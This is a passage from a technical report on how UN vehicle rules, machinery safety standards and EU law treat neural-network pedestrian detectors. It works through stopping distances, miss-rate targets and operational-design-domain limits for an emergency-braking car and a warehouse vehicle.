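The two texts have different legal effects because they belong to different treaties. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement must follow it and recognise one another's approvals. A GTR under the 1998 Agreement is closer to a template that each country considers adopting into its own law.

GTR No. 26 entered the UN's global registry on the day of the vote. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

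UN Regulation No. 185 must still pass a six-month objection period, which began when the United Nations (2026) sent its text to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which does not fit this timetable. A blocking minority looks unlikely given the broad support in the June vote.

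The guidance on interpreting the rules may arrive after the regulation itself, so the first applicants could have to work from a draft. The guidance contains explanations and examples, and according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026) it creates no new obligations. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the drafters planned to send the guidance to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

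### Amendments already planned

The drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate proposals by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Three of the topics they are considering directly concern perception.

Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems. It is concerned that investigators may not be able to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan does not yet propose requirements. It suggests the group first list the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own rules, and only then draft amendments.

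The United Kingdom has found requirements with no assessment provision and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. It asks whether to align, simplify or remove the whole assessment section. For now, an authority may have to work out for itself how to check a requirement, which makes differences between authorities more likely.

In a paper with its Vehicle Certification Agency, the United Kingdom has also raised the idea of approving an automated driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. A supplier could then avoid repeating the full assessment for each model. But it's hard to divide the requirements between supplier and car maker, and a supplier might withhold information that the car maker needs. The paper suggests still validating the system in the vehicles that use it. That is sensible for cameras, since a detector that works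 behind a car's windscreen may fail at the height of a truck's cab.

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The planned amendments support that view.

### The World Forum's working group on AI

These standards and regulations don't specify how an authority should judge a neural network. Germany and the United Kingdom raised the problem in *AI*, a proposal to UNECE's World Forum in March 2025. They wrote that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and that authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers developed the AI. The World Forum responded by creating an informal working group on AI.

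The group is writing a reference document that sets out uses of AI in vehicles, the risks at each stage of development and examples of good practice. It covers perception as well as planning and end-to-end systems. Much of the practice in the draft, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, comes from existing sources such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

The original plan allowed one year, but the draft was still unfinished in June 2026, and the World Forum extended the mandate by another year. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the chairs offered in July to help rework the draft because of problems with its structure, and the formal document is now due in June 2027.

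GlobalAutoRegs lists several proposed changes. One would scale the depth of the work to the risk, using ISO 26262's ASILs and the risk assessment in ISO 21448. Another would add the nine data properties in ISO/PAS 8800, such as completeness and traceability, as common criteria for checking datasets. A manufacturer could use these properties as a checklist, but they set no required score.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an "AI management system". Authorities would check how a company handles data, model development, testing and changes, much as they already check its processes for cybersecurity and software updates. One advantage, according to the Dutch presentation, is that authorities would need no AI test procedures for particular products and would not have to re-approve every model update. Skipping re-approval carries a risk, because retraining can make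 a detector better overall but worse at recognising wheelchair users, for example. An audit of the company's processes would catch this only if those processes include a test for it.

The reference document will not be binding, though the EU has insisted that it must not rule out binding requirements later. Sweden's representative said that the World Forum would eventually need to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI (March 2026 session report, in UNECE, *AI informal group*, 2026). Until it does, a developer can't know what an authority will want to see.

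### How the US, the EU and China use the UN texts

The EU normally brings UN Regulations into its own type-approval system, where they serve as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). It has also had its own rules for automated driving since 2022, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which resemble the new UN texts. The version on EUR-Lex sets performance requirements and tests, and requires documents from the manufacturer showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its type-approval system soon after its adoption.

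The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, so the GTR is the relevant text there. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, says that after a vote, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the GTR. A country that decides it cannot do so must notify the World Forum in writing and give the reason. In May 2026, the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and testing, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. A maker that sells only in the United States may therefore have no federal duty to write a safety case for some time.

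China also voted for the GTR and has said it is willing to implement it. Its representative told the World Forum's working party in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions. So a manufacturer that prepares one safety case for the UN rules will probably have extra work to do in China.

### Decisions left to the maker of the braking car

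A carmaker still has to decide who counts as a pedestrian and how its annotators should label people who are partly hidden, even if it follows ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 and its car passes the UN tests for emergency braking.

It must also choose the distance at which the detector has to find pedestrians. A vehicle braking hard from 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres for every half-second before the brakes act. A longer required range gives more margin, but pedestrians farther away are smaller in the image and harder to detect.

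The maker then has to set a maximum miss rate and say whether it applies per frame or per encounter. A single average could hide a poor result for children, so the maker may want separate limits for different groups, and for night and rain. It also has to decide how many encounters to test, how much of the evidence can come from simulation, and how many misses in customers' cars would justify retraining the network.

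The rules give makers little help in choosing a confidence threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false alarms, and a car with either of the two settings compared earlier might pass the same track test. The maker must decide how many needless emergency stops to accept in order to miss fewer people, and defend that choice in its safety case.

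## What robot and machinery standards require

Unlike the road-vehicle rules, the rules for factories and warehouses include a fixed test of whether a sensor detects people. The test works well for light curtains and laser scanners, which react to anything that blocks or reflects their light, but it doesn't work for neural networks. The standards committees have not yet finished a replacement.

### Test pieces and performance levels

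A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between two posts, usually in front of a dangerous machine. If a hand interrupts a beam, the machine stops. A driverless pallet vehicle more often has a safety laser scanner, a lidar mounted low on its front that scans a single horizontal plane. Engineers program a protective field, an area ahead of the vehicle long enough for it to stop in. If anything appears there, the scanner cuts the drive and the brakes come on.

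Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 m/s, its brakes act after 0.4 seconds and it then slows at 2 m/s². It covers 0.8 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so the field must be at least 1.8 metres long, plus an allowance for measurement error.

IEC 61496, the standard for these sensors, specifies detection tests using objects of a set size and surface. For a light curtain that protects fingers, the test piece may be an opaque rod 14 mm thick. For a scanner, it is typically a cylinder about 70 mm thick, roughly the thickness of a lower leg, with a dark surface that reflects only about 2% of the light. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, specifies tests of the whole vehicle using an upright cylinder of the same thickness and a larger one lying on the floor.

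A separate grade covers the reliability of the electronics. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Engineers choose the required PL on much the same grounds as an ASIL. A pallet vehicle can injure someone seriously and works near people all day, but they can usually step aside, which leads to PL d. ISO 3691-4 also requires PL d for detecting people. At that level, the safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the same limit as SIL 2. For a vehicle that runs 4,000 hours a year, that is less than one in 250 years. Manufacturers meet this limit with duplicated circuits, reliable components and self-tests.

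### Why a learned detector does not fit

A scanner that detects a thin, nearly black cylinder will also detect a thicker leg in pale trousers, because a larger and brighter surface returns more light. One difficult test piece therefore covers a very wide range of people. But nobody can say which person would be hardest for a neural network to detect. The network may detect a small child in dark clothes and miss a tall man in a bright jacket because he is carrying a sheet of cardboard. Detecting one dummy is weak evidence that it will detect anyone else.

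The performance level doesn't close this gap. Its failure rate covers hardware faults, on the assumption that a working device detects what it should. A network running on a duplicated, self-testing computer that meets PL d could still miss one person in a hundred.

If the vehicle has ten encounters an hour in which it would hit someone unless it stopped, the network must miss fewer than one in ten million of them to stay below one miss per million hours. This is only a rough comparison, because ISO 13849-1 doesn't define PL d as a limit on missed people, but a test-set recall of 99% is far too low to support a claim of that kind.

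The standards allow cameras. IEC 61496 has parts for camera-based devices that detect changes in a known background pattern or measure distance with two lenses. Like the scanner, these devices react to the presence of an object and don't have to recognise it as a person.

### The documents and their editions

| Document | Edition | What it covers | Use for a learned person detector |
|---|---|---|---|
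| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | 2025 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | Sets levels for safety functions, with no test for a network |
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Asks for PL d and physical test pieces |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants and person carriers | Requires risk assessment and safety functions, with no miss rate |
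| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | Safety-related parts of machine control systems | Applies to the computer and wiring more than to what the network learned |
| IEC 61496 | Part 1: 2020 | Light curtains, scanners and similar sensors | Has no part for learned recognition |
| IEC TS 62998 | Part 1: 2019 | Other sensors that protect people, including combinations | Offers a framework for an argument |

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition and reports that the new text leaves the method of risk assessment to ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. The new text also divides robots into two classes and associates PL d or SIL 2 with Class II, which covers all but small, slow and weak robots. It specifies more precisely than before how reliable a safety function must be, but it doesn't help anyone measure how well a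 camera recognises people.

ISO 13482 is the oldest document in the table. ISO has been working on a revision that would cover service robots more generally, but *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping certified systems compliant as they change, still cites the 2014 edition.

IEC TS 62998 is the most promising of the six for a learned detector, because it covers sensors for which no product standard exists. A maker has to state which people and objects the sensor must detect and under which conditions, and then show how dependably it does so. This is much like writing an ODD and a detection requirement for the braking car. IEC TS 62998 is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use where a full standard would be premature. The maker still has to find convincing evidence that the sensor is dependable.

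### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main guidance on AI for all of these industries. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements.

The report gives an example classification with two scales. One is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role. The levels below are from *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition of the report. The examples apply them to the warehouse vehicle.

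| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops the vehicle when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without making such decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty scanner window |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the stopping function |
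| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to develop a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the vehicle early, so the scanner stops it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network counts pallets on a separate computer |

The other scale is the technology class. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear function whose parameters they chose and understand. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No such methods are known for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network that runs on them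 is more likely Class II or III.

A person detector at level A1 is therefore acceptable in principle if it is Class II, but has no recognised route to acceptance if it is Class III. TR 5469's classification helps organise the argument, but doesn't settle which class a typical detector belongs to. That depends on whether the extra testing, monitoring and design measures are good enough, which the maker and the assessor are likely to disagree about.

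The table also limits learning after release to level D. At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development. ISO/IEC's reason is that a model that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which makes their earlier verification and validation less relevant.

A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in preparation. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 worked examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees is writing the series. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change substantially, so designing a product around one now is risky.

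### EU law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, so the maker cannot certify them itself. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

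"Self-evolving" doesn't clearly describe a detector whose parameters no longer change after training. A maker could argue that a frozen network doesn't evolve. An authority could answer that the network's behaviour came from machine learning and that the rule is meant for such components. The interpretation affects both the choice of assessor and whether the detector is high-risk under the AI Act, which treats a safety component in a machine as high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment.

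Both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would originally have applied to such a component. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law (Regulation 2026/1744), changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French occupational-safety body, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of an affected component. The maker should now need only one conformity assessment, under the Machinery Regulation.

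In the adopted text, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament require the Commission to write the AI Act's relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. These requirements include risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents. The AI Act's own high-risk rules for products apply from the same date, while those for a separate list of uses, such as biometric identification, apply from 2 December 2027. Cars were already on the AI Act's list of products regulated mainly through their own laws, so the braking car comes under type approval.

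The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without these additions for about eighteen months. EUROGIP notes that the regulation's general safety requirements are fully binding in the meantime, although no harmonised machinery standard for AI exists yet. A maker may instead follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements. But those standards are also late, which is one of the Council's reasons for the postponement. Nothing adopted so far sets a maximum miss rate, and the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy but leaves the figure to the maker.

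### Japan's wheelchair example

A guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) covers daily engineering work in more detail. *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021) describes how researchers tried the guideline on five applications, including a system that recognises people for a self-driving wheelchair. For the wheelchair, they concentrated on avoiding injuries and turned what they learned into an assessment sheet.

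The sheet starts with the system's functions and operating conditions, then covers the risk assessment. For each hazard, the team records which part of the wheelchair causes it, who could be harmed, how severe the harm is and how often it may occur. The team then assigns a countermeasure to the AI, to conventional safety engineering or to maintenance, and estimates the risk again. If the wheelchair could run into someone sitting on the ground, for example, the team might assign part of the countermeasure to the network and part to a bumper that stops the motor on contact. This assessment determines the network's required level for risk avoidance, which AIST calls AISL.

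The team specifies the data only after that. It lists attributes, such as posture or lighting, and records how many examples of each value are in the training, development and test sets. It also records accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and for each attribute value. Further columns cover the source and age of the data, possible contamination and how consistently annotators applied the labelling rules. Later steps cover the model, the maintenance plan and the link to functional-safety processes.

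Collecting data for every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. In another of the five trials, on images of magnetic tiles, AIST divided three image attributes into ten ranges each. Only 3 of the 30 single ranges had no images, but 170 of the 300 pairs of ranges and 895 of the 1,000 triples were empty. At its lowest quality level, the guideline allows a team to relax the coverage target where it can't collect enough data, provided the team records what the system tests must check instead. This is a sensible compromise, though it relies more on physical testing.

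The trials were exercises inside a research institute and used the guideline's first edition. AIST adapted the wheelchair sheet only minimally to the second edition. The trials show that engineers can follow the procedure, but not that a wheelchair developed this way injures fewer people.

### The warehouse vehicle with learned perception as its safety function

A scanner's sensing plane lies close to the floor, so the scanner can miss a raised fork or a person leaning out from a shelf. It also stops the vehicle for an empty box as readily as for a foot. A manufacturer might therefore want to replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network that detect people and stop the vehicle.

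This is usage level A1. ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for the function, but the standard's test cylinders can't be used to test a network trained to recognise people, because the network may correctly ignore them. The maker would have to agree on other evidence with an assessor, perhaps using IEC TS 62998, and argue that the network is Class II. Under EU law, the maker should also expect an outside assessment and, from August 2028, the added AI requirements.

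*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three architectural patterns that could help, taken from the draft of TR 5469. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects an unsafe condition, or a supervisor can keep the AI's actions within safe limits. If neither is possible, several learned components can vote. Egawa and Mariani recommend that these components differ, for instance in their developers, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Voting is the weakest of the three patterns for this vehicle because it relies entirely on learned components, which may all miss the same person.

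### The warehouse vehicle with a certified scanner

In the other design, the network handles navigation. It recognises people several metres away, slows the vehicle and plans a path around them. The certified scanner runs independently and stops the vehicle if anything enters the protective field. If the network misses a woman in the aisle, the vehicle drives towards her at normal speed until the scanner detects her legs and stops the vehicle.

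The safety claim now rests on a device with a known test and a known performance level. The maker can retrain the network to improve traffic flow without recertifying the scanner, as long as the network does not influence the scanner. That condition is easy to break on the many vehicles that switch to a longer protective field at higher speed. If the navigation software selects the field, it becomes part of the safety function, because an error could leave a short field in place on a fast vehicle. Field selection should instead rely on safety-rated speed sensors on the wheels.

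Even with good separation, navigation is probably level C rather than D. ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If a new version of the network stops slowing down for people, the scanner may have to trigger ten times as many emergency stops. Each stop can tip a load, and each close approach adds to the risk that the scanner misses someone in a blind spot. So the maker still has to test the network, and at level C the vehicle cannot keep learning in use.

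Under the amended AI Act, AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A maker can argue that the scanner removes that danger. This argument works for a person standing in the aisle, but not for an open loading dock, where the vehicle could drive over the edge because the scanner detects nothing in front of it.

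For most warehouse vehicles today, the certified-scanner design is much easier to defend. It suits a slow machine that, unlike the braking car, can safely stop for any object, though some of those stops will be needless.

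## Turning a hazard into a measurable perception requirement

Engineers state a hazard for the whole car, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path, but they test a detector on images. To turn the hazard into a requirement for the detector, they have to work out which people it must find, how far away, how quickly and how reliably. They usually describe the operational design domain (ODD) first, then identify the hazard, allocate part of the risk to perception and write the requirement.

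### Describing the ODD in measurable terms

The braking car's ODD can be fairly summarized as "town streets by day and under street lighting, in dry weather and rain", but two engineers could disagree about whether a particular video falls within it. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a vocabulary for settling such questions. It divides an ODD into scenery elements (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (including other road users and the car itself). Whoever writes the ODD must give an objective measure for every attribute.

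*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the first edition of the British specification PAS 1883, suggested figures for many attributes. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux, night means less than 1 lux, and anything in between is low ambient light. ISO 34503 was developed partly from this document. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

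These classes are too broad for the braking car. A lit street often gets only 5 to 20 lux, so it falls into the same class as a gloomy afternoon with a hundred times as much light. The maker needs its own lower limit. An illustrative ODD might look like this:

| Attribute | Limit | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Surfaced town streets | Satellite position and a map |
| Speed | Up to 50 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors |
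| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour, averaged over one minute | Windscreen rain sensor, roughly |
| Snow | None falling or lying | Thermometer and camera, unreliably |
| Light | At least 5 lux at the road surface | Camera exposure, roughly |
| People | All ages, on foot or in wheelchairs | Only with the detector itself |

General terms in an ODD can commit a maker to more than it intended. Under ISO 34503, an ODD that allows an attribute also allows everything listed beneath it, so a maker that writes "rainfall" has included cloudbursts. The standard also lets one limit depend on another, for example a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

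ISO wrote the standard mainly for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, so using it for emergency braking goes beyond its main purpose. Khastgir noted that the British version might also be relevant at lower levels, and the vocabulary works just as well for a car with a driver.

A measurable ODD can also help to find gaps in a dataset. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes breaking a plain-language ODD into dimensions such as road type and weather, turning these into a formal set of scenarios, and mapping each image in a dataset to the scenarios it represents. Scenarios with no images would show where data are missing. This is a doctoral research plan, and Rabe has yet to test it on real datasets.

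### From the hazard to perception's share of the risk

Safety cases have often made claims about the vehicle and the detector without explaining how they are connected. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier template. One claim limits crashes to 89 per million miles, and another states that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the number of crashes.

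Salay and colleagues describe each hazard as a driving situation in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash, paired with the set of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. For the braking car, the situation is that a pedestrian enters the car's path and the driver does not react, and the error is that the detector misses the pedestrian for so long that the car cannot stop. Failing to detect a man walking away on the far pavement is still an error, but it's not part of this hazard. Engineers then set separate limits on how often the situation arises and how often the error occurs in it.

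Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a simple formula for the same purpose:

λ = λₚ · pₛ

Here λ is the rate of collisions, λₚ is the rate of perception errors, and pₛ is the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The full model sums this product over missed objects and false alarms, and over different speeds and road types. Oboril and colleagues start from one severe accident per 100,000 hours for human drivers and aim for a tenfold improvement, to one collision per million hours. Using recorded traffic on German motorways, they conclude that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵, which by the formula's units means one error per 100,000 hours.

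The formula assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful for emergency braking, because darkness, rain and low sun make pedestrians harder for both the driver and the camera to see. Suppose that 5% of all encounters take place in poor light, but half of the dangerous ones do. If the detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in poor light and 1 in 10,000 otherwise, its average miss rate is about 0.06% over all encounters. Over the dangerous encounters it is about 0.5%, more than eight times as high. The maker should therefore define the miss rate over encounters in which the car needs to brake.

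Suppose the maker decides that the whole braking function may fail in 3 out of 10,000 such encounters. It allows one of those failures for perception, one for the brakes and tyres, and one for everything else. Perception's target is then **one missed encounter in 10,000**. If a million cars each needed the function once in ten years, missed detections would lead to about ten collisions a year. This target is only an illustration. A real maker would have to justify its own from accident data, and testing a system against this one would take tens of thousands of encounters.

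### How far away the detector must find a pedestrian

The required range follows from the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during the delay *t* before the brakes act, and then v²/2a while slowing down at a constant rate *a*:

d = vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 m/s. For a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the formula gives the 7 and 12 metres mentioned earlier, about 19 metres in total. On a wet road, where deceleration might reach only 5 m/s², braking takes 19.3 metres and the total is about 26 metres. Rain is in the ODD, so the car needs a confirmed detection at 26 metres.

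The detector has to start finding her earlier than that, because tracking software usually needs several frames before it accepts an object as real. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, during which the car covers 4.6 metres, so they begin about 31 metres away from her. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier truck example, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 55 pixels high at that distance, and a child 1.1 metres tall is about 35.

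The detector also has to detect pedestrians outside the car's path. Without braking, the car would cover the last 26 metres in 1.9 seconds, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.6 metres in that time. So someone still on the pavement when the car has to start reacting may be in front of it when it arrives.

Some people appear too late for any detector to prevent a collision. If a car travelling at 50 km/h confirms a pedestrian only 15 metres ahead, after she steps out from behind a van, it will still hit her on a dry road, but at about 29 km/h. The maker has to decide whether to count such encounters towards the detector's target. It makes sense to give them a separate requirement based on impact speed, because otherwise the target would mix detector failures with collisions that no detector could have prevented.

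### The finished requirement

| Part | Illustrative requirement for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Object | Any person on foot or in a wheelchair, of any age and in any posture, including someone pushing a bicycle |
| Range | From 31 metres, in the car's path or within 2.6 metres of it |
| Time | Confirmed within ten frames, before the car is 26 metres away |
| Error | Distance overestimated by no more than 0.5 metres |
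| Rate | No more than one missed encounter in 10,000, with separate limits for children and for low light |
| False alarms | No more than one needless emergency stop per 100,000 km |

The requirement limits distance errors because a detector can find a pedestrian but misjudge where she is. On a wet road, if the detector puts her 2 metres too far away and the car brakes at the last moment that estimate allows, it hits her at 16 km/h. Oboril and colleagues group such errors with missed detections, since both make a dangerous situation look safe. The maker can allow for an error of half a metre by having the car brake slightly earlier.

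Without the last row, a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would meet the requirement. How long a false alarm lasts also matters. On the motorways that Oboril and colleagues studied, a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. Traffic in towns is slower but closer together, so the braking car needs its own analysis.

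### Why per-frame miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and one detection in the ten frames is enough for the car to brake. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing her in all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, which is a billion times better than the target.

The calculation is valid only if detections in different frames are independent, but successive frames are nearly identical. If the detector misses a woman because her dark coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss her a thirtieth of a second later too. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detections are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

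Suppose instead that 5% of pedestrians are hard to detect and the detector misses them in 80% of frames, while it misses everyone else in about 1%. The overall miss rate is still about 5% per frame, but the chance that the detector misses a hard-to-detect pedestrian in all ten frames is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Because these pedestrians account for 5% of encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten frames in about 0.5% of encounters, or roughly 1 in 190, which is over fifty times the target rate.

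Simulations also suggest that the length of gaps in detection matters more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how the following car's perception failed. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. The 75% figure comes from simulated car-following, so it doesn't carry over to pedestrians.

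A requirement can limit how many misses may occur in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies Salay and colleagues' template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The paper nevertheless treats every miss in the region of interest as hazardous, which is stricter and easier to check. A team that does this will reject some detectors whose brief gaps in detection would not have affected braking.

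### A worked example at pedestrian crossings

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived safety requirements at each level, from the vehicle down to the data, for a self-driving car on British roads in daylight. They began with the requirement that the car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and assumed that nobody steps into the road anywhere else.

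This led to three performance requirements for the detector. It must identify pedestrians on or within a metre of the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. It must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame in five. It must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. Further requirements cover the full range of the ODD and faults such as a scratched lens.

The 50 metres are based on comfortable braking from 60 km/h on a damp road, which slows the vehicle by about 20 km/h each second. But braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres. The other 25 may be meant for reaction time and a safety margin, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not explain them. An assessor would want that explanation to judge whether a detector that works only up to 40 metres is good enough.

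The limit of one frame in five relies on the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame. The limit is ambiguous. If it applies to every group of five successive frames, long gaps are impossible. If it applies to the whole approach, a detector could miss a pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames out of 100. At 30 frames per second, that is two-thirds of a second, in which the car travels 11 metres.

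Gauerhof and colleagues then wrote fourteen requirements for the data and compared them with JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD lacked British pelican crossings, fog, running pedestrians and people with umbrellas. Most of its pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. They concluded that JAAD was insufficient for their scenario, though such a dataset could help refine the requirements.

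They also trained a detector on it and calculated its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several false-alarm settings. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. An adult at the braking car's distance of 31 metres would be in the second group. A current detector would probably do much better than this small network from 2020, but the difference between the two groups shows why a requirement needs to state the distance at which it applies.

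The team could not test the one-in-five limit because it had no system for tracking detections across frames. Salay and colleagues called the example compelling but pointed out that it offers no general method for deriving the detector's requirement from the car's. The example also sets no tolerable failure rate, so strictly speaking a single bad encounter would violate its requirements. SMIRK, the open-source braking system, has a comparable set of written requirements.

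### Sixteen interviews about outdated requirements

Even a good requirement becomes outdated when the camera or the model changes. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) studies this problem in the car industry. It uses "requirements debt" for the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team will have to fix later.

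Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers online between March and June 2025, for about an hour each. The interviewees included engineers, architects and managers from car makers, suppliers and data-labelling companies, mostly connected with the Swedish industry. The paper says they came from 13 companies, but its list of interviewees names only 11. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the team grouped more than 800 passages into five themes.

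The main finding is that requirements change more slowly than the systems they describe. Developers retrain a model or add a function such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, but often leave the accuracy thresholds and acceptable uncertainty unchanged. New sensors cause similar problems. If the braking car gets a camera with a wider lens, for example, pedestrians take up fewer pixels, and the old test results at 31 metres no longer apply. Some expectations never get into the requirements document, so nobody writes a test for them. One interviewee added that safety tests once common to Europe are now being adjusted country by country, which leaves companies with several versions of the same requirement.

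The interviews are good evidence of how requirements become outdated, but not of how often this happens or how much harm it causes. Saeeda and Abraham argue that the debt leads to more missed detections and false alarms, but they did not measure either. They recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and updating requirements whenever the data or model changes, which seems sensible and fairly easy to do.

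### Limits that the car cannot check

ISO 34503 requires makers to define ODD attributes so that an automated system can tell whether it is still within them, but does not cover the requirements for monitoring. The braking car's rain limit is hard to monitor because a rain sensor on the windscreen gives only a rough reading and a weather service reports an average over a wide area. Khastgir warned that rainfall at the car's position can be much heavier than such averages. According to its scope, BSI's new guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe rain in space and time, as well as support for monitoring.

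The maker could instead choose a limit that the camera can measure, such as the distance at which it can still make out lane markings. The maker also has to decide what the system does beyond that limit. An automated taxi can pull over, but an emergency braking system can only warn the driver and either switch off or keep running without a proven miss rate. Keeping it running is probably better for pedestrians in most cases, as long as false alarms do not increase too much, but the safety case shouldn't rely on that benefit.

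### Undefined classes and borrowed targets

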